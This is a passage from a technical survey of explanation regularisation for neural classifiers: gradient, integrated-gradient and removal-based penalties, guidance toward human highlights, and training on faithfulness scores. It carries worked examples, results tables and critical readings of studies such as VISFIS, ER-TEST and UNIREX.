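Summing the log-probabilities of all the labels keeps the penalty effective when the model is confident. With two labels, let $p$ be the probability of the first and $z$ the difference between the logits. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of $z$, while the gradient of $\log p + \log(1-p)$ is $(1-2p)$ times the gradient of $z$. At $p = 0.99$ these factors are about 0.01 and −0.98, so a penalty on the gradient of $p$ would nearly vanish, while a penalty on the gradient of the sum would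 not. At $p = 0.5$ the second factor is zero, so the penalty on the marked features is zero. Neither version helps if a layer inside the network has saturated, because the gradient of $z$ is then close to zero.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test. With a penalty on the gradients inside the squares, it reached about 96% on the test, the same as when it was trained on digits without the squares.

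In another test, either of two independent rules was enough to classify small coloured pictures, and the network always learned the rule about the corners. Penalising the gradients at the corners made it learn the other rule. For this to work, the corners had to be marked on about 5% of the pictures, or on only 50 pictures if every training batch included some of the marked ones.

Choosing $\lambda_1$ is hard because the validation data usually contain the same misleading clue as the training data, so a value may do well on validation only because the network still uses the clue. Ross and colleagues advise raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the task loss are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant 1,000. If $\lambda_1$ is much too high, the network ignores the task and guesses at random.

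Their only training experiment on text used no human annotations. They trained a series of classifiers on newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, and penalised each classifier for having large gradients where the earlier ones' gradients had been largest. The most important words changed from one classifier to the next, but test accuracy was unstable.

They also concede that gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. *Right for Better Reasons* makes the related objection that input gradients only approximate this boundary. It instead constrains influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction.

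### Integrated gradients with a target

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used integrated gradients to avoid the saturation problem. Their penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $t_i$ is its target. Words without a target add nothing. They trained a small convolutional network, which detects short sequences of words, to find toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. An ordinary version had learned to treat words such as "gay" as signs of toxicity, so they gave identity terms a target of zero.

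The classifier's probability that "I am gay" was toxic fell from 0.915 to 0.141. On sentences built from templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful", the AUC (the chance that a toxic sentence scores higher than a harmless one) rose from 0.885 to 0.952. F1 on real comments rose slightly, from 0.728 to 0.752. A simpler remedy, replacing all identity terms with one placeholder, reached an AUC of 0.930 on the templates but lowered F1 on real comments to 0.607. Liu and Avci admit that their classifier also ignores an identity term when someone uses it as an insult.

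They then tried the opposite, giving known toxic words a target of 1. This helped a lot when the classifier was trained on only 1% or 5% of the data, and less as the data grew. With so little data, though, a rule that flags every comment containing a listed word did better than either classifier.

A target of 1 also conflicts with completeness, which requires the scores in a comment to add up to the change in probability from the baseline. That change can't exceed 1. If a comment contains two listed words and both reach their targets, the scores of the other words must add up to −1 or less, even if those words are neutral.

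Liu and Avci did not use the explanation loss to update the word embeddings directly, partly because the second derivatives would have been slow to compute. The embeddings still changed because the task loss kept adjusting them to fit the rest of the network. The nearest neighbours of "gay" were mostly insults in the ordinary classifier and mostly neutral words after training with the explanation loss. Training the ordinary classifier took one minute. Adding the explanation loss raised this to six minutes with 10 steps of integrated gradients and 30 minutes with 50 steps.

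Expected gradients replaces those steps with one random point per example. Erion and colleagues take the baselines from the same training batch by shifting the batch one place, so each example serves as the baseline for another. They also drop fixed targets. For data on gene activity, their penalty is

$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(\bar\phi_i - \bar\phi_j)^2$$

where $\bar\phi_i$ is the average size of gene $i$'s score and $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the known link between two genes. Linked genes should therefore get similar scores, but nobody has to say in advance how important any gene is.

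Erion and colleagues also applied the same penalties to plain gradients, so their study helps test the attribution method itself. On the gene data, the version with expected gradients predicted patients' responses to cancer drugs better than an ordinary network did, while the version with plain gradients did not improve predictions significantly. Randomising the links removed the benefit. Expected gradients also did better on noisy images and on small samples of health records. However, the image penalty lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 93% to 85%. On text, using a random baseline would mean mixing the embeddings of two unrelated sentences word by word.

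### Penalising the effect of removal

A removal loss is simpler to write. If $M$ is the set of words that should not matter, the leave-one-out version is

$$\lambda\sum_{i \in M}\big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})\big)^2$$

Kernel SHAP looks harder to differentiate, because its scores come from a regression. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, use the formula for the solution:

$$\phi = (S^\top W S)^{-1} S^\top W\,Y$$

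Each row of $S$ records which features one altered copy keeps, $W$ holds the weights of the copies, and $Y$ holds the model's output on each copy minus its output on the empty input. Only $Y$ depends on the parameters, so each score is a fixed weighted sum of model outputs. With two words, the score of the first is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(Y_1 - Y_2 + Y_{12})$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are for each word alone and $Y_{12}$ is for both. Its derivative is the same combination of the three derivatives. To save passes, Ying and colleagues score only a few features of each example at a time, sometimes just one. Training visits the data many times, so every feature gets scored eventually.

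A loss could use replacement scores in the same way, but a predictable word would add little to it. Squaring the score also squares its factor of $1-q$, where $q$ is the language model's probability for the original word. At $q = 0.95$ the squared factor is 0.0025, so the classifier could rely heavily on the word with almost no penalty.

### Group names in hate-speech classifiers

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, used a language model differently. They took sampling and occlusion from *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019). The method averages the effect of blanking out a phrase over several rewritings of the words around it by the language model. Kennedy and colleagues penalised the result for the names of groups, such as "Muslim" and "black":

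$$\alpha\sum_{w \in x \cap S}\phi(w)^2, \qquad \phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{context}}\big[s(x) - s(x_{\setminus w})\big]$$

Here $S$ is the list of group names and $s$ is the "hate" logit minus the "non-hate" logit. Training used five rewritings of the five words around each name.

The sampling and occlusion penalty is milder than leave-one-out because it averages over contexts before squaring. Suppose a group name raises $s$ by 2 in hostile sentences and lowers it by 2 in neutral ones. Leave-one-out gives a penalty of 4 in both cases. If the rewritten contexts are half hostile and half neutral, sampling and occlusion averages 2 and −2, so the penalty is 0 and the classifier can keep using the name together with its context.

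Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, using a list of 25 names. They also ran the classifiers on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the names. They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, so they counted every "hate" label as a false alarm. The table includes results from a reproduction by Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*.

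| Training | F1 on Gab, original | Accuracy on news, original | F1 on Gab, reproduction | Accuracy on news, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Names deleted from all posts | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
| Leave-one-out penalty | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Sampling and occlusion, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| Sampling and occlusion, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.7 | 90.1 | – | – |

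In the original results, the leave-one-out penalty did about as well as deleting the names, which makes sense, since the penalty trains the classifier to always ignore them. Sampling and occlusion with $\alpha = 1$ removed as many false alarms and kept an F1 about 3 points higher.

Purohit and colleagues got lower scores almost throughout, but the weaker sampling and occlusion penalty again improved both measures, by about 4 points each, with standard deviations of 3 to 7 points. They say they reproduced the improvement on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. But in their results, accuracy on news articles fell from 91.9% to 90.9%, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had reported a rise from 92.3% to 95.4%.

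Kennedy and colleagues also found that after training, the group names became less important and words such as "poisoned" and "infection" became more important. They measured this with sampling and occlusion, the same method the training penalty used, so it is weaker evidence than the drop in false alarms. An epoch of training took 2.5 times as long as usual with the leave-one-out penalty and about 4 times as long with sampling and occlusion. Both took far less time than integrated gradients.

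### A word that is already saturated

A gradient penalty and a removal penalty can push a model in opposite directions. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a word changes the output by $\tanh(wx)$, where $x$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and $w$ is a parameter. The word should not matter, so training should move $w$ towards 0.

The gradient at $x = 1$ is $w(1-\tanh^2 w)$, and the effect of removing the word is $\tanh w$. These are the two penalties:

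| $w$ | Squared gradient | Squared removal effect | Direction in which the gradient penalty pushes $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.21 | down |
| 0.77 | 0.200 | 0.42 | almost no push |
| 1.5 | 0.073 | 0.82 | up |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.99 | up |

At $w = 3$ the word controls the output almost completely, yet its squared gradient is only about 0.0009. Training can reduce this penalty further by raising $w$, which pushes the tanh deeper into saturation. The removal penalty is about 0.99, and training reduces it by lowering $w$. The gradient penalty switches from lowering $w$ to raising it where $w\tanh w = 0.5$, near $w = 0.77$.

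This may be less of a problem when the penalty applies from the start, because a new network usually has small weights. Ross and colleagues trained their networks that way. The risk is greater when a developer adds the penalty to a finished model that already depends on the word.

The removal penalty also has a weakness: its slope at $w = 3$ is only about 0.02, so it moves $w$ in the right direction but slowly. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the same score and slope here, because of completeness. With expected gradients, using the same baseline and one random point, only about a quarter of the points push $w$ down, but those pushes are much stronger than the upward ones, and the average slope is about 0.67. The noise makes the penalty too large, about 2.0 on average instead of 0.99, but here it also helps $w$ escape saturation.

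The result also depends on which outputs the penalty may change. Ying and colleagues treat the output on the full input as a constant in their removal penalties, so that only the task loss controls how the model handles intact inputs. In the tanh example, the removal penalty would then have no effect, because the output without the word is always $\tanh(0) = 0$ and only the full output depends on $w$.

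### A direct comparison on images

The example suggests that removal and integrated gradients should be better targets than plain gradients. Ying and colleagues compared all three, but on questions about pictures rather than text. Their model, UpDn, divides a picture into boxes around the objects it detects and uses these boxes as a text model uses words. To remove a box, they set every number that represents it to −1. The pictures in their main dataset, CLEVR-XAI, are computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, so the relevant objects for each question are known exactly.

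The first loss had only one extra term, which rewards similarity between the model's scores and the correct highlights. The table gives accuracy on about 14,000 development questions. The budget is the number of extra forward and backward passes per example. Keep-one-in scores a box by removing all the others, and average effect scores it by comparing random sets of boxes with and without it.

| Attribution method | Budget 0 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
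|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 71.07 | – | – | – | – |
| Plain gradient | – | 71.03 | – | – | – |
| Expected gradients | – | – | 71.80 | 71.75 | 71.54 |
| Leave-one-out | – | 70.89 | 71.11 | 70.99 | – |
| Keep-one-in | – | – | 71.04 | 71.16 | – |
| SHAP | – | – | 71.05 | 71.18 | 71.18 |
| Average effect | – | – | 71.05 | 71.03 | 71.15 |

Expected gradients scored about 0.6 points higher than the rest. The other results were within 0.3 points of each other, or about 40 questions, which is less than the sampling error of a single accuracy figure (about 0.4 points). Larger budgets hardly helped.

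The order changed when Ying and colleagues tuned their full loss, which has several more terms. Averaged over five seeds, the plain gradient reached 72.55, expected gradients 72.43 and keep-one-in 71.92. They call the plain gradient the best method, but its lead over expected gradients is only about 17 questions. The methods also aren't fully comparable, because expected gradients explained the model's predicted answer and the other two explained the correct answer. It is safest to conclude that no family was clearly the best target.

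The more faithful method also wasn't the better training target. In a separate test on models that had learned to cope with missing boxes, keep-one-in scored better than the plain gradient on both comprehensiveness (18.2 vs. 16.0, higher is better) and sufficiency (3.3 vs. 5.0, lower is better), but it still came last of the three methods in the final tuning.

### Removal as data augmentation

Part of the full loss, called VISFIS, doesn't compute attributions at all. It uses the highlights to create new training examples. One term keeps only the highlighted boxes $x_e$ and trains the model to give the correct answer $y$. Another keeps only the remaining boxes $x_u$ and trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all answers:

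$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = \text{CrossEntropy}\big(f(x_e),\,y\big) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{unc}} = \text{KL}\big(\text{uniform},\,f(x_u)\big)$$

Two of the extra terms need only ordinary passes over altered pictures. The other two use attributions. One rewards agreement with the highlights, and the other pushes the scores of unimportant boxes towards zero.

The main test used questions with a different mix of types from the training set. The table shows how much each part contributed:

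| Training | Computes attributions | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | no | 36.80 |
| Random boxes removed | no | 39.08 |
| Highlighted boxes kept | no | 40.91 |
| Highlighted boxes kept, uncertainty on the rest | no | 41.54 |
| Agreement with highlights only | yes | 41.61 |
| Full VISFIS loss | yes | 43.78 |
| Full VISFIS loss, random highlights | yes | 33.28 |

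Augmentation alone added 4.7 of the 7 points, and the two attribution terms added the other 2.2. Removing random boxes added 2.3 points without using any highlights. This method is close to the training on erased inputs that Hase and colleagues proposed. For a developer who has human highlights, augmentation is the better first step because it is simpler and gave most of the benefit.

The fall to 33.28 with random highlights matters because earlier methods for such questions had improved accuracy even with random highlights, so their gains can't have come from the information in the highlights. Ying and colleagues also randomised the highlights for one term at a time. Accuracy fell to 36.70 when random highlights determined which boxes were kept, probably because some pictures then never showed the relevant object. It fell to 39.58 when the highlights were random for the agreement term. When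 they were random for the term that shrinks the scores of unimportant boxes, accuracy was 44.20, slightly higher than with the correct highlights. That term may act as a general restraint on the model, whichever boxes it applies to.

The gains were smaller on two datasets of real photographs (3.1 and 2.5 points) and for LXMERT, a larger pretrained model, on CLEVR-XAI (1.1 points).

Ying and colleagues then asked whether accuracy improves because the model's attributions come to resemble the highlights. Across their models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14. They found a much stronger relationship in about four million individual predictions. When an attribution was highly faithful by the removal measures, the model was right about 90% of the time if the attribution matched the highlights closely and about 12.5% if it matched poorly. When the attribution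 was unfaithful, plausibility made almost no difference to accuracy.

This fits the idea that a model answers correctly when it uses the relevant objects, but it doesn't prove that training on highlights improves accuracy this way. An easy question could produce both a correct answer and a good attribution. The full VISFIS loss also lowered average agreement with the highlights, from a rank correlation of 0.29 to 0.23, while raising accuracy.

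## Whether matching human highlights changes what a model relies on

Explanation regularisation is meant to make a model rely on the words people marked, and thereby help it on unfamiliar text, where shortcuts from the training data no longer work. Better accuracy on unfamiliar text doesn't confirm that the model relies on those words, because an extra loss can help a model in other ways.

### Gains on unfamiliar data

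*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) makes the most hopeful case for text. They trained BigBird-Base, a BERT-like model that accepts long inputs, on sentences from film reviews (SST) and tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and full-length film reviews (Movies). For a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, they trained on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human highlights, and tested on another dataset, MNLI.

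They guided input times gradient, the attention weights of the last layer, and UNIREX, which trains a model to produce the scores. They left out perturbation methods because those need more compute, so none of their explanation losses involved removing words.

They also compared six ways of measuring the distance between the scores and the highlights, which are 1 for marked words and 0 for the rest. With mean absolute error, a marked word that scores 0.7 adds a gap of 0.3. The order loss is more lenient. It requires only that each marked word $t$ score at least as high as every unmarked word $j$:

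$$\sum_{t}\left(\min\left(\frac{\hat r_t}{\max_j \hat r_j} - 1,\ 0\right)\right)^2$$

If the highest unmarked score is 0.4, a marked word with 0.3 adds $(0.75-1)^2 \approx 0.06$, and one with 0.5 adds nothing.

The table gives accuracy on Movies followed by F1 on MNLI. Ordinary training scored 89.8 and 46.2.

| Distance measure | Input times gradient | Attention | UNIREX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 90.0 / 54.2 | 95.8 / 48.6 | 82.5 / 47.0 |
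| Mean absolute error | 95.5 / 52.4 | 96.2 / 50.3 | 94.5 / 44.2 |
| Huber (a mix of those two) | 91.8 / 54.0 | 96.0 / 50.3 | 88.7 / 46.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 92.0 / 53.7 | 94.8 / 51.3 | 74.7 / 40.9 |
| KL divergence | 93.0 / 46.6 | 96.7 / 49.7 | 91.0 / 47.0 |
| Order loss | 84.5 / 55.3 | 95.5 / 50.7 | 91.8 / 44.4 |

On SST, every version scored between 93.8% and 94.9%, compared with 94.2% for ordinary training. The gains appeared on unfamiliar reviews, where guiding attention with mean absolute error added 6.3 points on Movies, 2.7 on Yelp and 1.5 on Amazon. No combination was best on both tasks. The order loss with input times gradient gave the highest score on MNLI but lowered the score on Movies by 5 points.

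Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, which are made by editing test examples to change their meaning. They counted a case as correct only if the model classified the original and all its edited versions correctly. On film reviews, the share of correct cases rose from 73.9% to about 81% when they guided either attention or input times gradient with mean absolute error. On sentence pairs, it rose only from 16.8% to at most 18.0% with the same measure.

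These averages come from only three training runs each. On Movies, the ordinary model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Two runs at 93.75% and one at 82% would give that average and spread. If that happened, the best result with mean absolute error was only about 2.4 points above a normal run.

Other results in the study suggest that the content of the highlights mattered less than expected. Marking every word in a general list of sentiment words worked about as well as highlighting individual sentences. With input times gradient and mean absolute error, accuracy on Movies was 95.8% with the list and 95.5% with the highlights. More highlights didn't reliably help. When the researchers highlighted a random 5%, 15% or 50% of the training sentences, accuracy on Movies was 92.4%, 86.2% and 89.8%, respectively.

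Joshi and colleagues also started with 1,000 labelled sentences and asked crowd workers for annotations. Thirty minutes of highlighting (16 sentences, by their time estimates) helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling new sentences (615 labels). They suggest that the new labels helped slowly because different annotators had produced them. Even so, 16 sentences seem too few to teach a model which words express sentiment.

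### Checking with attributions that training did not guide

Ferreira and colleagues tested the first step directly. They used the same type of model, SST sentences and mean absolute error, but trained each version 15 times. They guided top-layer attention, attention rollout or input times gradient, then computed attributions with the methods they had not guided. Other reasonable attribution methods should also give the marked words higher scores if the model has come to rely on those words. If only the guided method's scores change, training has probably reduced the explanation loss without changing what the model relies on.

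The table shows agreement with the human highlights on SST, measured as the percent chance that a marked token scores higher than an unmarked one. Random scores would give 50. "Joint" training adds the explanation loss with a fixed weight, while "constrained" training, explained below, forces that loss to be low. ALTI, like DecompX, tracks the contents of the network's vectors as well as its attention weights. The explanation loss did not use either method's scores.

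| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Joint, input times gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
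| Constrained, input times gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 |

Guiding attention more than doubled attention's score and raised ALTI's slightly, while the other methods' scores did not change. Ferreira and colleagues also compared word rankings between guided and ordinary models, and between ordinary models with different random seeds. For every method except attention, the two differences were about the same size.

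An explanation loss on top-layer attention is easy to satisfy because that attention covers only the last step in which the model mixes information between words. By then, the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words. Suppose the annotator marked "superb" but the classifier relies on "plot". A lower layer can build the vector at the position of "superb" from 10% "superb" and 90% "plot". The top layer can then put 95% of its attention on that position and 5% on the position of "plot", which holds only "plot". This satisfies the loss, even though about 90% of the resulting mix comes from "plot".

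Rollout multiplies the weights along each route through the layers. Leaving aside its adjustment for information that bypasses attention, it gives "superb" $0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.095$ and "plot" $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.905$. A loss on rollout would therefore penalise this indirect route. The layer-by-layer results fit this account, since guiding top-layer attention changed agreement with the highlights only in that layer.

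Joint training with rollout or input times gradient barely changed even the guided scores. When the researchers trained on the explanation loss alone, input times gradient reached 84.3, so the model could match the highlights. But they had chosen the training settings that gave the lowest classification loss, and the explanation loss stayed high with those settings. Giving the explanation loss more weight reduced it but made the classification loss worse. The small gain from 50.7 to 53.8 is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model does match the highlights.

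### Forcing the explanation loss down

To find out, Ferreira and colleagues put a limit $b$ on the explanation loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

They set $b$, the limit on the explanation loss, close to the lowest value that training on this loss alone had reached. The weight $\lambda$ is no longer fixed. It grows while the explanation loss is above $b$, which increases that loss's influence on training.

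Under this constraint, guiding top-layer attention still had almost no effect on the DecompX score. Guiding the two methods that cover the whole model worked better. Guiding input times gradient raised its own score to 81.5 and raised the scores of all the other methods, though DecompX gained only 2.8 points. Guiding rollout raised DecompX by 18.4 points. This is better evidence of a change in what the model relies on than the rise in ALTI, because ALTI combines layers in much the same way as rollout.

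The classifiers paid for this in accuracy. These are average F1 scores:

| Training | SST | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Joint, attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Joint, input times gradient | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Constrained, attention | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
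| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Constrained, input times gradient | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that relying too heavily on plausible words makes a classifier less robust. The drop to 75.8 on Movies is weaker support for this than it looks, because the standard deviation was 15.1, so some runs must have done very badly. The constrained model also hardly favoured the marked words in those long reviews. Agreement rose only from 58.1 to 61.6 for input times gradient, and fell from 70.0 to 56.7 for attention. The model may have failed on Movies because the constraint disrupted training, rather than because it relied too much on the marked words.

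The rollout results are easier to interpret. Judging by DecompX, the model did change which words it used, but F1 fell by 3.3 points on SST and by 1.4 to 2.5 points on the other datasets, with much smaller spreads between runs. The targets may be one reason for the drop. The SST highlights come from a rule applied to people's sentiment ratings of phrases, and the loss gives every marked word the same target.

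A local target such as top-layer attention is therefore a poor choice for changing a model's reasoning, because training can meet it by changing one layer. A target that covers the whole model, such as input times gradient, is harder to meet that way. But training can still change input times gradient while hardly changing the effect of removing the word, as with the saturated tanh in the previous section. That may be why DecompX scores barely changed with it.

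DecompX doesn't necessarily show what the model relies on either. Ferreira and colleagues chose it partly because it and ALTI scored best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency for ordinary models. Deleting the marked words from the inputs to both ordinary and guided models would be a more direct check. The study covers only one pretrained model and one task. DecompX and ALTI needed too much time or memory to run on the long Movies reviews.

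### Other reasons for better accuracy

Joint training improved F1 in all 12 comparisons on unfamiliar data, even though DecompX showed no change in reliance. This may be because joint training produced fewer bad runs. With guided attention, the standard deviation on Movies fell from 4.4 to 2.4, and Ferreira and colleagues note that poor runs exaggerate the average improvement. By the reported spreads, only the gain for attention on Yelp is more than twice its standard error. The 12 comparisons also share the same ordinary models, so a few bad ones would make every kind of guidance look good.

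Fewer bad runs are useful to a developer who can train only one model. But this benefit doesn't require the model to rely on the marked words, and a developer could get it more easily by training several ordinary models and picking a good one, if there were a way to identify it. There may be no such way, since neither F1 on SST nor agreement with the highlights predicted which models would do well on unfamiliar reviews, even when agreement was measured on those reviews.

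The extra loss might also act as a general regularizer, much like adding noise during training. *VisFIS*, the study of questions about pictures, tested this with random highlights and found that its full loss did worse than ordinary training. For text, *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) describes a related control on a Mistral model, with written explanations in place of highlights. Real explanations worked best, but fine-tuning on random tokens instead still beat fine-tuning with no explanations, so part of the gain did not depend on the explanations' content.

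A good control for highlights would mark the same number of words in each sentence, chosen at random, with the same loss weight and at least as many seeds as Ferreira and colleagues used. If random marks help as much as real ones, the loss is acting as a general restraint on the model. If real marks help more, the highlights contain useful information, but the model may have learned it without relying more on the marked words. Only the non-guided attributions, or removing the marked words, can show whether it relies on them more. Comparing medians as well as averages would show how much of the gain comes from avoiding bad runs.

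### Newer studies and larger models

The benefit looks no more dependable on newer small models. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) guided last-layer attention toward human highlights in BERT, ModernBERT and two small text generators, Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M, using 14 tasks and three seeds. Average F1 improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, but the improvement was consistent across resampled runs in only about 10, half of them with BERT.

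The best result was in deciding whether a sentence contains an argument, where BERT's F1 rose by 14% on new topics and by 1% on familiar ones. The two generators didn't benefit. Kamp and colleagues also found that guided models with different seeds didn't agree on individual texts more often than unguided ones did. This is some evidence against the idea that the loss makes training more stable, although two models can have similar F1 scores and still make different mistakes.

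A hate-speech classifier shows how little a match with highlights can mean. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, guided a single attention head in BERT, which has 144. These are the results for English posts:

| Measure | Plain BERT attention | Guided attention |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with highlights (F1) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
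| Ranking of marked words (area under the precision-recall curve) | 0.778 | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |
| Classification (F1) | 0.674 | 0.682 |

The overlap quadrupled, but this measure depends on a cutoff between highlighted and other words. The ranking of the words got slightly worse, and so did comprehensiveness. Eilertsen and colleagues describe the explanations as more faithful, but only the sufficiency score supports this. They also report that guiding any head in layers 6 to 11 worked about equally well, which they take as a sign of robustness. This result is also consistent with a head being able to learn to reproduce the highlights whatever role it plays in the classification.

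On larger models, the strongest evidence comes from a planted shortcut. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, trained models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters to predict cancer risk from a list of attributes. In the training data, an irrelevant attribute such as clothing size rose and fell with a real cause such as weight. In the test data it didn't. An assistant language model, following a few handwritten examples, marked which words each answer should depend on. The loss was

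$$\sum_i \max\left(0,\ \alpha - \frac{C_i}{N_i}\right)$$

where $C_i$ is the average attention from position $i$ to the marked tokens and $N_i$ is the average to the others, taken over all layers and heads. If $\alpha = 5$ and the two averages are 0.06 and 0.02, the ratio is 3 and the loss is 2.

On one version of the task, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the changed data rose from 64.5% to 90.5%. A model that still relied on clothing size would get many of those answers wrong, so the rise is direct evidence of changed reliance, obtained without an attribution method. This was a favourable case, because the marks identified exactly the words that the shortcut competed with. On ordinary maths and reasoning tasks with no planted shortcut, Han and colleagues report an average gain of only 1.56%.

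None of the losses in these studies, or in the work of Joshi and colleagues or Ferreira and colleagues, matches a removal score to human highlights. Kennedy and colleagues used a leave-one-out penalty for the narrower aim of making a classifier ignore group names. The nearest recent work on large models is *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), which tries to stop reasoning models from basing safe behaviour on the formatting template around a request. It runs the model once on the whole input and once with attention to the template blocked, and penalises differences between the two. In reinforcement learning, it trains the model with the template blocked towards safe answers that the model gave with the template visible. This pushes the effect of removing the template towards zero, but doesn't use human highlights.

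Using attributions to train large generators is otherwise still mostly a proposal. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) suggests weighting tokens by their attribution scores when training on people's preferences between answers. It recommends computing those scores with layer-wise relevance propagation rather than gradients, which are noisier.

A removal target compares final outputs, so it would block the detour through lower layers. But training could still raise the removal score of "superb" by making the model react more strongly to the gap where the word was, without changing how it handles the full review. Anyone who tries such a target should therefore check the result with a different replace function, and with a method such as DecompX that leaves the text intact.

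## Whether optimising a faithfulness score yields more faithful explanations

Developers can also train directly on the removal tests, which requires no annotators to highlight words. They train the classifier, or a separate network that explains it, until the classifier's confidence falls when the top-ranked words are removed and stays high when only those words are kept.

Optimising a faithfulness score raises it, but there are several possible reasons. The attribution may have become better at finding the words the classifier uses. The classifier may have started to use the words the attribution picks. Or the classifier may have changed only its response to texts with words missing, in which case the explanations of its predictions on ordinary reviews are no better. Most published results can't rule out this last possibility.

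### How UNIREX trains a classifier to fit its explanation

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, replaced the attribution formula with an extractor, a BERT-like network that reads the text and gives each token a score. A training step works as follows:

1. The extractor scores every token.
2. Software selects the top-ranked tokens at several cutoffs. For each cutoff it builds one text without those tokens and one with only those tokens.
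3. The classifier processes the full text and the shortened ones. Training updates it to lower the usual classification loss plus a comprehensiveness loss and a sufficiency loss.
4. If the text has human highlights, an optional plausibility loss trains the extractor to match them.

Write $C$ for the classifier's loss on a text, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. For a full text $x$ and selected tokens $r$, the two new losses are

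$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = \max\big(-m_c,\ C(x) - C(x \setminus r)\big) + m_c$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}} = \max\big(-m_s,\ C(r) - C(x)\big) + m_s$$

Suppose the extractor selects "superb" in "Dull plot but superb acting", and removing that word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.35. $C$ is then 0.11 for the full text and 1.05 for the shortened one. If the margin $m_c$ is 1, the comprehensiveness loss is 0.11 − 1.05 + 1 = 0.06. The loss reaches zero once the probability falls to about 0.33. Without the margin, training could lower the loss without limit by making the classifier ever more certain of the wrong label.

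With a positive margin, the sufficiency loss rewards a classifier for being more confident on the selected words alone than on the whole text. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern when they reduced a question to "did", and they treated it as a fault.

Selecting the top tokens is not differentiable. A tiny change in a token's score usually doesn't change which tokens are in the top 10%, so the two losses give the extractor no gradient. They train only the classifier, while the extractor learns from the human highlights. In one version of UNIREX, the extractor and classifier share most of their layers, so each loss affects both. When there are no highlights, UNIREX can take its scores from integrated gradients and train only the classifier.

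### What raised the scores

Chan and colleagues tested UNIREX with BigBird-Base on five datasets. These are the results on film-review sentences (SST), averaged over three training runs. Agreement with highlights is the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100.

| Source of the scores | Faithfulness losses | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with highlights | Accuracy |
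|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 3 steps | no | 0.119 | 0.258 | 49.9 | 93.8 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | no | 0.265 | 0.199 | 57.7 | 93.8 |
| Integrated gradients, 3 steps | yes | 0.292 | 0.171 | 48.1 | 93.0 |
| Separate extractor | no | 0.142 | 0.255 | 84.4 | 94.9 |
| Separate extractor | yes | 0.319 | 0.167 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
| Extractor sharing layers | yes | 0.302 | 0.113 | 82.6 | 93.7 |
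| Random scores | yes | 0.171 | 0.327 | 44.9 | 94.1 |
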